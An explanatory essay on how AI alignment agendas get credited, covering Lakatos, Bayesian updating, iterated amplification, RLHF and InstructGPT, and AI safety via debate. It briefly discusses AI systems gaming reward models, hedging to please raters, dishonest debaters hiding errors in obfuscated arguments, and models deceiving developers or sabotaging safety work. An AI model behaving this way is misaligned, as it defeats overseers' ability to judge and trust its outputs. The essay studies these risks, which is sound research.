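# How alignment research agendas get credited with later work that did not vindicate them

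## What an alignment agenda claims and what would vindicate it

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing it when the systems become more capable than the people who supervise them. This is difficult because developers train language models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an industrial process in which simple update rules run for millions of steps, over billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and trillions of tokens (short pieces of text). The institute adds that researchers lack a concise theory that would predict the result. So a developer knows what the training rewarded but knows much less about what the model learned from it.

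Much of the field is concerned with future systems. In Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, the alignment team says it aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. It admits that a central problem is finding concrete work that people can do today and that will still matter after AI has changed the world.

An alignment research agenda is a line of research with a shared aim or method, plus a claim about how the research will help make advanced AI safe. *Methodology*, which explains how one yearly review of technical AI safety sorts its papers, treats an agenda as an abstraction that spans many papers and organisations. The work may be linked by similar methods, similar aims, or only a set of leaders and their collaborators. Some agendas are tightly organised, while others have no leader, and the people working on them may not think of themselves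 as members of anything. The same paper can be filed under several agendas, which hints at the problem with assigning credit. A reviewer who files a paper under an agenda has noted a resemblance, but has not checked whether the paper grew out of the agenda or tested its founders' claims.

An agenda's central claim is the one it most depends on. It is part of a theory of change, the stated chain of steps from doing the research to a safer outcome. In an invented example, an agenda's founders want to train AI assistants to help human judges. Their theory of change might have four steps: the assistants learn to point out errors; judges with assistants catch errors they would have missed alone; this still works when the AI being judged is much cleverer than the judge; and developers adopt the method in time. The third step is the central claim. An excellent paper on the first step may provide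 no evidence about the third.

### The technical terms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of getting a language model to behave as people want. People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the original model until its answers score well with the reward model. Because this training depends on people's judgements, it rewards a long program with a subtle flaw if the raters cannot see the flaw. Scalable oversight covers methods that aim to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided, for instance by giving the judge a second AI that looks for mistakes.

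Other researchers look inside the model. As a neural network processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one such list, *a*, and computes a weighted sum, *w*·*a* + *b*. A positive result means "yes" and a negative one means "no". Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labeled examples, such as a few thousand sentences marked true or false. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the labeled property, or about something that correlated with it in those examples. It does not show that the model uses that information, or that the probe will work out of distribution, on data that differ in kind from the training examples.

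A baseline is a simpler or existing method that researchers compare a new one against. For a probe that detects false sentences, an obvious baseline is asking the model whether each sentence is true.

### Why an agenda is harder to refute than a hypothesis

One quick experiment can refute a hypothesis, as when someone predicts that a probe will reach 90% accuracy on a certain dataset and it reaches 70%. A research agenda can survive any number of such failures, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the standard account of why in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968). He described a research programme as a series of theories with a shared "hard core" that its adherents have decided not to give up. Around the core is a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which the adherents change when a prediction fails. Lakatos illustrated this with an imaginary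 astronomer who never questions Newton's law of gravitation. When a planet is slightly off its predicted path, the astronomer proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling on it. When telescopes find nothing, the astronomer proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the small planet, and sends a satellite to look for the cloud.

The researchers who proposed the assistant-and-judge agenda have the same freedom. After a bad experiment they can blame the judges' training, the choice of task, or a model too weak to give useful help. Lakatos thought such stubbornness was often rational, but he required each new version of a programme to predict something its predecessor did not, and at least some of those predictions to come true. He called programmes that meet this requirement progressive and those that do not degenerating.

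A programme gets credit only for predicting new facts that its rivals don't also predict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Imre Lakatos* explains. Lakatos's favourite example was Halley's comet, which returned when and where Halley had calculated from Newton's mechanics, with a precision that no competing theory could offer. Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's amendment that an old fact can also count if nobody devised the programme's core to explain it. Under this rule, Einstein's general relativity gets credit for explaining Mercury's odd orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades.

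Relabelling and drift are two ways of failing the test that matter a good deal for alignment. After Newton's success, some followers of Descartes, who held that all motion comes from things pushing on each other, relabelled gravity as a kind of push. This predicted nothing new, and Lakatos dismissed it as merely linguistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos accused the philosopher Rudolf Carnap of drift. Carnap set out to show how evidence can partly confirm scientific theories, broke the problem into sub-problems, solved some of those, met further sub-problems, and ended with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Carnap's supporters could point to steady progress throughout. Lakatos did not object to replacing the original problem with one at least as interesting, but he complained that Carnap's replacements were less interesting.

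### Three things an agenda can get credit for

An agenda can inspire work, produce a useful tool, or be right in its central claim, and success at one does not imply success at the others. Lakatos gives an example from chemistry. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine, at 35.5, did not fit, so Prout's followers supposed that the samples were impure and spent decades inventing better ways to purify chemicals. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that Prout's idea was baseless. Lakatos judged the purification work worthwhile even if Stas had been right. Prout's idea turned out to have a basis, because two forms of an element can differ in weight and still behave identically in every chemical reaction, so no chemical purification could have separated them. Prout's followers had inspired research and built good tools, but the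 evidence that rescued their central claim came from Ernest Rutherford's school of physicists, as a by-product of a quite different programme.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between the "context of discovery", in which someone arrives at an idea, and the "context of justification", in which people test or defend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Discovery* associates the terms with Hans Reichenbach and their sharpest use with Karl Popper, who held that an idea's origin has no bearing on its validity. Some later writers divide inquiry into generating an idea, pursuing it and validating it. An agenda that gets many people to run experiments has done well at the first two, but prompting an experiment is not evidence for the agenda's central claim. The same entry reports a sociological view that communities confer the label "discovery" afterwards, through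 negotiation and the stories they tell about who did what. Assigning credit to alignment agendas involves some of this labelling.

### How far a result should move belief

Vindication, then, needs a stricter meaning than success. Evidence vindicates an agenda when it is much more likely if the central claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Write C for the central claim and E for the new result:

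P(C given E) = P(E given C) × P(C) ÷ [P(E given C) × P(C) + P(E given not-C) × P(not-C)]

Suppose an observer gives the assistant-and-judge claim a 30% chance of being true. In a later paper, judges with an AI assistant do better on a reading quiz than judges without one. That result was 90% likely if the claim is true, but also about 80% likely if it is false, because almost any help improves quiz scores. The updated probability is (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7), or about 33%, roughly three points higher than before.

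In a second version of the experiment, the AI under judgement is far more expert than the judge and is trying to mislead. Success might then be only 20% likely if the central claim is false, so a success would raise the probability that the claim is true to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%. The agenda is the same in both cases, as is the 90% chance of success if the claim is true. Only the chance of success if the claim is false has changed, and people tend to leave that number out when they cite a success.

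Weak results add up slowly. It would take thirteen independent results like the quiz to raise the observer's belief as much as the single hard experiment does, and papers that share a model, a dataset and a code base are not independent. An easy test can lower belief in an agenda much more than it can raise it. If the assistants had not helped even on the quiz, the observer's belief would have fallen from 30% to about 18%.

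The percentages are invented, and two informed people will choose different ones. The exercise still forces them to say where they disagree.

### Three questions to ask of later work

- Did the later work use an idea particular to the agenda?
- Did it beat what someone without the agenda would have done?
- Does the result bear on the central claim?

An idea may not be particular to an agenda even if later work cites the agenda or shares its vocabulary. Researchers with many different agendas now train on human ratings, fit probes and have one model check another. A rough check is to remove the agenda's terms from the description of an experiment and see whether the experiment changes. If it doesn't, the case looks like that of the Cartesians and gravity.

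An agenda's counterfactual contribution is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can rerun history, so people often have to rely on the baseline in a paper instead. That comparison is fair only if the researchers gave the simple method as much data, tuning and computing power as the new one. Even if the new method clearly beats a fair baseline, another group might have found the same method a year later.

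The arithmetic above helps answer whether the result bears on the central claim. Researchers often cannot measure what they care about, so they use a proxy task, which they can measure and which should show whether they are making progress. A good score on the proxy supports the central claim only to the extent that a poor score would have been likely if the claim were false. If later work fully satisfies the other two questions but fails this one, the agenda has still produced a useful tool and deserves praise for that.

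### The case for leniency

Many researchers would call these tests unfair to young work, and the history of science partly supports them. If the earth moves round the sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift over the year. Astronomers looked for this shift from 1543 onwards but did not detect it until 1838, long after they had accepted that the earth moves, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Lakatos himself wrote that "one must treat budding programmes leniently", and a case from his own circle shows why. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ by environment was a degenerating programme. Thirteen years later James Flynn documented large gains in IQ between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

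Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend argued that such reversals create a dilemma. If funders cut off every degenerating programme, they will end some that would have recovered. But if calling a programme degenerating obliges nobody to do anything, the verdict is hard to distinguish from having no standard. Lakatos replied that appraising a programme is separate from advising people whether to pursue it, and that they may keep working on a degenerating one as long as they admit its failures. This gives funders little guidance, but it is about right for assigning credit, which requires an honest record of what has happened so far.

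The philosopher Larry Laudan similarly distinguished accepting an idea from pursuing it. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) argue that it is appropriate to rely on looser reasoning, such as analogy and rules of thumb, when pursuing an idea, because often no evidence exists yet and the work is meant to produce it.

*How do we know that good research is good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes research that is good because it works from research that is good because "we all agree it's good". It argues that because nobody has aligned a superintelligence, even an experiment with a clear outcome yields only a prediction that the work will help. In the meantime, respected researchers decide which work is good, and they owe their standing to earlier judgements of the same kind, much as a search engine ranks pages by links from other highly ranked pages. The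 essay suggests that this may be the best arrangement available, but that it could become a matter of fashion. One commenter objected that people can agree on 67 × 23 without consulting anyone's reputation, and that alignment researchers should likewise examine the reasons a piece of work would help.

The excuse does not apply equally to all alignment work. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes research that experiments or proofs can check from conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it, and places a lot of alignment research in the first group. Leniency also has a downside. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a polemical post-mortem, describes two hypothetical newcomers. Alice takes on a hard problem, sees correctly that she is getting nowhere, and leaves. Bob picks an easier one, has something to show after a few months, and keeps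 his funding. Bob's results are easy to see, but it is very hard to measure how much they matter. If this happens across a field, the visible successes will cluster where success was likely anyway, which is the 80% case in the arithmetic.

Weaker evidence can still justify pursuing an agenda. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, reports that Laudan proposed judging a young research tradition by its rate of progress. A tradition that has solved fewer problems than its rival may still deserve pursuit if it is solving them faster. The result depends on which problems are counted, and Carnap's urns would have scored well, so the problems should be ones that the founders named at the start. Fischer also counts indirect gains, such as new experimental methods and the training of researchers, but these show only that an agenda is useful, not that its central claim is right.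 A successful early prediction that rivals would not have made is stronger evidence, even on a small model, and Duerr and Fischer treat such successes as a legitimate reason to continue.

They also point to experiments that will be very informative whatever the result. Physicists justified the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider partly on the grounds that ruling the particle out would be as informative as finding it. The hard version of the judge experiment is somewhat similar, because success would raise the observer's probability from 30% to 66% and failure would lower it to about 5%.

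## Iterated amplification and training from human feedback

Paul Christiano's iterated amplification is a real agenda that closely resembles the invented assistant-and-judge agenda. Christiano received a PhD in learning theory in 2017, then did alignment research at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan 2021). In those years he wrote about amplification and, with colleagues, built RLHF, the method OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT. RLHF is probably the most commercially successful product of alignment research so far. Some people who were at OpenAI disagree about whether its success is also evidence for amplification.

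### How amplification is meant to work

A person can check a summary of one page but not a plan for a national power grid. For tasks like the grid plan, Christiano proposed building a supervisor out of many small pieces of work, each of which an ordinary person could do.

1. Developers train a model to answer questions as a careful person would after a few minutes' thought.
2. They give that person a harder question and several copies of the model. The person splits the question into parts, hands the parts to the copies, and puts the answers together.
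3. They train a new model to imitate the person and the copies working together, so that it gives in one step an answer that took the group many.
4. They give the person copies of the new model and go back to step 2.

Suppose the person always asks ten sub-questions. If copies of the first model answer them, the person's answer draws on eleven sessions of thought, the person's own and ten imitated ones. The second model imitates all eleven, so a person with ten copies of it can draw on 111 sessions, and one round later on 1,111, though no session lasts more than a few minutes. The limit of this process is an endless tree of people who can each pass questions to further people. Christiano called it HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH".

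The safety argument works by induction. In *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of the field, former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo summarises it as the idea that if imitating humans is safe, then combining many imitators should produce something more capable that is still safe. The first model is safe because it does what a well-meaning person would do. A well-meaning person with safe helpers is also safe, as is a model that imitates the person and helpers together, and the same reasoning applies to each later round. The central claim is that safety is preserved in every round, including rounds in which the model is much more capable than the person. The argument also needs hard questions to break into parts that a person with helpers can handle.

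Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that this hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the copies, and Ngo broadly agrees. If no single copy can design a power grid but the whole tree can, the extra ability must come from how the copies divide the work and combine the answers, and so could any extra danger. Each copy might honestly answer an innocent question while the answers add up to a plan that no copy, and perhaps not even the person at the top, would have approved.

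Ordinary mistakes add up too. If each of 111 sessions is 99% reliable and any error spoils the result, the tree gets the answer right about a third of the time. The person could ask two copies the same question, or ask a third to look for errors, but this only helps if the checking improves as fast as the questions get harder. Someone would have to test that on questions the person can't answer alone.

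Two proposals related to amplification date from around 2018: Geoffrey Irving's debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems. According to Ngo, alignment researchers discussed amplification far more than either.

### What OpenAI built

Christiano started with RLHF rather than amplification. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he explains that amplification, like every other proposal more elaborate than RLHF, needed a model that could learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought such learning was impractical, so they took no interest in what might go wrong with it later. He worked on RLHF partly to change that.

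The first project, in 2017, applied RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games, with people comparing clips of behaviour. Christiano had considered using feedback from an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing. Christiano then planned a language version for the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification with language models for the end of that year. He now says both timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic. An early attempt in mid-2017, before transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models), did not look good enough to scale up.

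Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, also intending to start with RLHF and move on to debate. The team he led finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. When he left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and the team produced a more polished version that summarised Reddit posts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of that work, describes the method. The researchers first trained a model to copy summaries that people had written, then applied RLHF, with labellers choosing between new summaries. Nobody broke the task into smaller tasks, and a labeller could read a whole Reddit post in about a minute.

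The team used decomposition to summarise books. Few raters will read a novel to judge one summary of it, so the model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until one was left. Raters could judge each step against a manageable amount of text. This is the nearest that OpenAI's line of language models came to amplification, and it made it practical for people to supervise work they would struggle to judge directly. It was also a fairly easy test, because the researchers chose how to split the task in advance and a book already comes in an order that makes this simple. A rater with enough time could still read the whole book and check.

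| Year | Work | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Atari games and simulated robots | Human comparisons only |
| 2018 | Amplification on small synthetic problems | Decomposition |
| 2019 | Continuing text in a given style; summaries | Human comparisons only |
| 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | Human demonstrations and comparisons |
| 2021 | Summaries of whole books | Decomposition with human feedback |
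| 2022 | InstructGPT | Human demonstrations and rankings |
| 2022 | ChatGPT | Human feedback, without decomposition |

The two rows with decomposition are side branches, and the products came from the work in the other rows. Ryan Lowe led the work of applying the summarisation method to OpenAI's commercial models, which produced InstructGPT, and Christiano left at the start of 2021 to go back to theory. ChatGPT also drew on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, presenting WebGPT as an alignment project on the grounds that models would be more honest if they could look things up. A researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

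### InstructGPT and the model it beat

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained on internet text to predict what comes next. GPT-3 often responded to a request by continuing it. For example, when asked how to steal from a grocery store, it produced a list of similar questions. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

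The contractors first wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 training prompts. This produced the supervised models. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the models' responses to each of a further set of prompts, about 33,000 in all. A 6-billion-parameter reward model learned from the rankings to give every response a score *r*, such that

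P(a labeller prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

A response that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73% of the time. In the last stage the supervised model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted it to earn a higher value of

*r*(response) − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the supervised model)

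The second term penalizes the new model for drifting away from the supervised model. Without it, the new model can produce odd responses that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. The researchers also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training, because models given only the new training got worse at several standard language tasks.

In a widely quoted result, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Accounts differ on which version of GPT-3 it was. Ngo quotes the result from OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), and adds in brackets that the losing model had been "trained with supervised fine-tuning", citing the paper's first figure. This misreads the figure, which uses the supervised 175-billion-parameter model as a baseline and plots how often each model won against it. The researchers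 chose that baseline because its performance was near the middle of the models compared. The paper's abstract, its list of main findings and the figure's caption all name GPT-3 as the model that the small InstructGPT beat, as does the announcement.

Ouyang and colleagues add that the small model beat GPT-3 even when they gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. Two of the researchers spent an hour each competing to write that prompt, and they used the one with the highest reward model score. The percentages that often appear beside this result are for the largest InstructGPT, which labellers preferred to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time and to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time.

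The supervised model is the relevant baseline for assigning credit, because anyone can hire people to write good answers and train a model to copy them without any interest in alignment. Beating GPT-3 shows that some training on human data is better than none, but InstructGPT has to beat the supervised model to show that the reward model and reinforcement learning added something. The paper reports that it did so about 73% of the time against the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, though people quote this result much less. It is better evidence for Ngo's view that RLHF mattered than the sentence he relied on.

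The comparison is not quite fair, because InstructGPT got everything the supervised model got, plus rankings on 33,000 prompts and roughly twelve times as much computing power for fine-tuning. We can't tell from the 73% how a supervised model would have done if OpenAI had spent the same money on more and better demonstrations.

Ngo reports another problem in a footnote. Beth Barnes, founder of the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks the advantage is probably overfit, because the model was trained on labellers' preferences and then judged by labellers. Ngo finds this plausible but doesn't think it changes his point much. Ouyang and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. They hired a second group of labellers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. They also trained reward models on four-fifths of the labellers and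 tested them on the rest, and accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%.

That mostly rules out overfitting to the tastes of particular contractors, but not to what contractors in general can notice. The second group came from the same hiring companies, and if both groups miss the same kind of error, their agreement won't reveal it. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into repeating common falsehoods, offers slight evidence of this. In one standard setting, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT gave true answers 29.7% of the time, against 31.2% for a GPT-3 of the same size, although more of its answers were both true and informative. The larger InstructGPT models were clearly more truthful than GPT-3.

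### The dispute over credit

Ngo argued in August 2026 that whatever merits amplification and its sister proposals had on paper were "immediately decoupled" from the engineering their inventors went on to do. He finds little in the RLHF papers to distinguish them from the work of a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable AI. He also sees an inconsistency between Christiano's case for amplification, which relied on the safety of imitating people, and the papers' use of reinforcement learning, which was added because it performed better. A model that imitates a person does what that person would do, whereas one trained with RLHF does whatever earns a high rating. Christiano agrees that an RLHF-trained model will probably look for outputs that people rate highly, even if it gets the ratings by harmful means.

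The rough check from the previous section supports Ngo here. Removing every amplification term from the description of InstructGPT would not change the experiment. In *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an early reader recommended the paper even to people interested only in capabilities, because of the hundredfold difference in size.

Ngo also says that people took the success of Christiano's forecasts as support for OpenAI's research directions and overall strategy, because Christiano worked there and did not criticise the company publicly. Christiano had argued that AI would improve gradually rather than in one sudden leap, and that people might build very powerful AI without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. Ngo thinks events have vindicated both claims. But a forecast about the pace of progress is not evidence that amplification works, let alone that a particular company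 should build larger models. Ngo's account deserves some weight because he was close to events, and he admits that he voted down a post critical of such companies at the time. However, he does not quote anyone drawing the inference, so this part of the history rests on his recollection.

Christiano's defence of RLHF research is more modest than the credit other people have given him. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* he argues that it is hard to work on difficult alignment problems before anyone has implemented the basic solution. Researchers who want to fix RLHF's failures need a working version to study. Without one, they are arguing about speculative faults in a system that nobody has built. He adds that debate and recursive reward modelling use the same components as RLHF, and that the field needs people who know how to get a theoretical idea working in practice. He does not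 say that RLHF's success proved amplification right, and he asks readers to reject "a vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment.

He also responded to the criticism that RLHF did harm by making AI profitable sooner. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", that imitation learning works nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

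Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where Christiano published the essay, was baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also did not think the work was bound to happen. ChatGPT came out well over a year after GPT-3, and no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF except Anthropic, which shared many of the same people.

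Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free, easy-to-use chat program released before the public had noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

They argued over two natural experiments. The first compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only text-davinci-003 had gone through full RLHF with a reward model. Christiano thought the difference between the models was real but modest, and some heavy users agreed while others did not. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on the outputs human reviewers rated highest. Both models therefore depended on human ratings, so comparing them can only show what the reinforcement learning step added.

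The second was Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in February 2023. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it with supervised learning only, and called the result "economically unviable". But he was guessing at Microsoft's methods from outside the company, and a commenter replied that Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. In 2026, Ngo also used Sydney as evidence. He had stronger evidence from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said of his company's chatbot, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

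Christiano and Habryka ended up closer on the size of the effect than they began. Habryka had been counting all investment in AI, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano was probably happy to accept that. Christiano expected a delay of one to four weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka expected eight to sixteen.

Another commenter pointed out that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, as the defence claims, then the alignment researchers did little good by developing it early, as well as little harm. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. That is fair, but it means the value of the early work depends on what the head start was for.

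### Supervising work that people cannot judge

Christiano wanted the head start so that researchers could move on to methods such as amplification sooner. He considers the best argument against his own impact to be that researchers could have waited, because most of the follow-up methods did not work well with GPT-3 and seem to have started working only with later models. He had expected debate and decomposition to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. This failed prediction does not refute amplification, but a record of RLHF's successes would leave it out.

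RLHF did vindicate the more modest claim that models can be trained on a practical number of human judgements. Many researchers had thought that training would need far too many of these expensive judgements. InstructGPT needed rankings on 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI put the fine-tuning at less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. Amplification depends on this claim too, so it would have looked much worse if RLHF had failed. But RLHF was an easy test, so its success raises confidence in amplification by less than failure would have lowered it.

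InstructGPT has almost no bearing on amplification's central claim. According to a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip any evaluation for which they lacked the expertise. This was sensible for a product, but it removed the cases that amplification is about. InstructGPT's method relied on people being able to judge the answers, so it was about equally likely to succeed whether or not amplification can handle answers they can't judge. By the arithmetic of the previous section, someone who gave amplification a 30% chance before InstructGPT should still give it about 30% afterwards. The researchers called RLHF a building block for several proposals to align superhuman systems, but acknowledged that their approach did not directly face the problems that arise only with such systems.

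One of their observations is slightly more relevant. InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, though more than 96% of its training prompts were in English and very few involved code. Perhaps a model trained to be helpful on tasks people can check will also be helpful on tasks they can't. If so, amplification may be less necessary than Christiano thought, so it would be odd to count this in its favour. The evidence is also thin. The researchers picked the example prompts by hand and did not measure the behaviour, and when they asked for a story in Swedish, the model wrote most of it in English. Any French speaker or programmer could have checked the answers, so the examples tested tasks that were rare in the training prompts, not tasks beyond human judgement.

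InstructGPT provides more direct evidence of what happens when the judge is flawed. The model tended to hedge. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. The labellers rewarded answers that sounded humble, and the model learned to sound humble even when the answer was obvious. People easily spotted the problem in this case because they already knew what would happen to the pumpkin.

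Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the same effect under controlled conditions in 2023, in an experiment covered in Lambert's RLHF course slides. Human raters would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label the data. They trained smaller reward models on those labels and then optimised against them. The smaller models' scores kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell. The fall was much sharper when the reward model was small. Without the gold model, the researchers would have seen only the rising scores, as would developers of a system that nobody can judge. The exact curves may not carry over to human raters, but the experiment shows why high scores from a judge aren't evidence that the judge is good enough.

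Amplification was supposed to supply the better judge. Ngo argued in 2026 that Christiano, Irving and Leike justified RLHF as a first step towards the next thing in scalable oversight, and that to a first approximation "this next thing never came". He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and says that neither went very far. He thinks debate is the only one of these approaches with substantial theoretical results. Christiano has moved on to research on heuristic arguments, which are informal mathematical explanations of what a network does. Ngo treats this as a different line of work.

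Anthropic handed more and more of the judging to AI instead of building up a human judge piece by piece. It started with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model's feedback replaces much of the human feedback. Ngo, an outsider unsympathetic to Anthropic, thinks the company now delegates judging to AI too haphazardly to know reliably whether its models are deceiving it.

In reply to Ngo, Jan Kulveit pointed out that researchers get almost no credit for holding back, and Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote a long defence of RLHF. Marks argues that researchers had to study RLHF before debate, because otherwise they could not have told whether any apparent benefit of debate came from the debating or just from having human labels. This is a good reason to have studied RLHF, and it applies equally to amplification. But it makes RLHF the baseline that amplification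 would have to beat, and a strong baseline is harder to beat. Marks also thinks that AI safety has gone better than it might have, for instance because current models mostly don't cause havoc. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but he attributes most of them to luck and warns against treating them as proof of a good strategy.

Marks describes a plan somewhat like amplification. Developers build a series of AI systems, each of which helps make the next one safe. Each system must fail to take over, must not sabotage the safety work, and must do that work well enough to be useful. The plan keeps amplification's repeated cycle but drops the part meant to guarantee safety, in which every model imitates a person working with helpers the person already has reason to trust. Even if the plan succeeds, it would therefore provide little evidence about whether Christiano's original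 induction holds. Ngo objects that developers have no solid signal of how close a system is to taking over, so the plan can appear to be working until it fails.

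## Debate between AI systems and the experiments that use the name

Debate is closely related to amplification, but researchers have tested it much more thoroughly. The work on it includes theorems, several experiments with human judges and, since 2026, some fairly successful training runs. Debate also shares its name with a popular technique for getting more accurate answers out of language models that involves no supervision by a weaker judge. People who cite "debate" results sometimes confuse the two.

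### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them compete for a human judge's approval in a zero-sum game. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, whereas in most later experiments the researchers assign them opposite answers.

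The debates are for training, and afterwards the system can answer questions without holding one. The hope is that a system trained to win debates will give honest answers from the start, because an opponent would expose dishonest ones. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

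Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison of the two places would also cover things like beaches and temperatures, and would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints. The debate follows a single branch of that tree because each debater attacks the other's weakest point, so the judge only has to settle the last disagreement.

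### The theorem and the trouble with optimal play

To make this precise, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such judges can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI proposes answers and the judge only checks them, they can handle the class NP. When two debaters alternate, Alice can force a win on question *q* exactly when

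there is an *x*₀ such that, for every *x*₁, there is an *x*₂ … such that *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

Alice picks *x*₀ and *x*₂, Bob picks *x*₁, and so on. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, formulas like this cover all of PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. So for any problem in PSPACE, optimal debate with some fast judge gives the right answer.

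Counting prime numbers shows how debate works. Alice says how many primes there are below about a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits that half again, and after twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge can then catch a false count by checking the addition and testing whether that number is prime, even if the judge couldn't have counted all the primes.

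But Bob has to know which half is wrong. The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally and puts no limit on their computing power. Suppose that Bob can't count the primes either, and that Alice's error is always in only one half. Then he has to guess right twenty times in a row, and his chance of doing so is about one in a million. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the general difficulty as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, and do it so that neither debater can find the error. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater would say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can't tell them apart.

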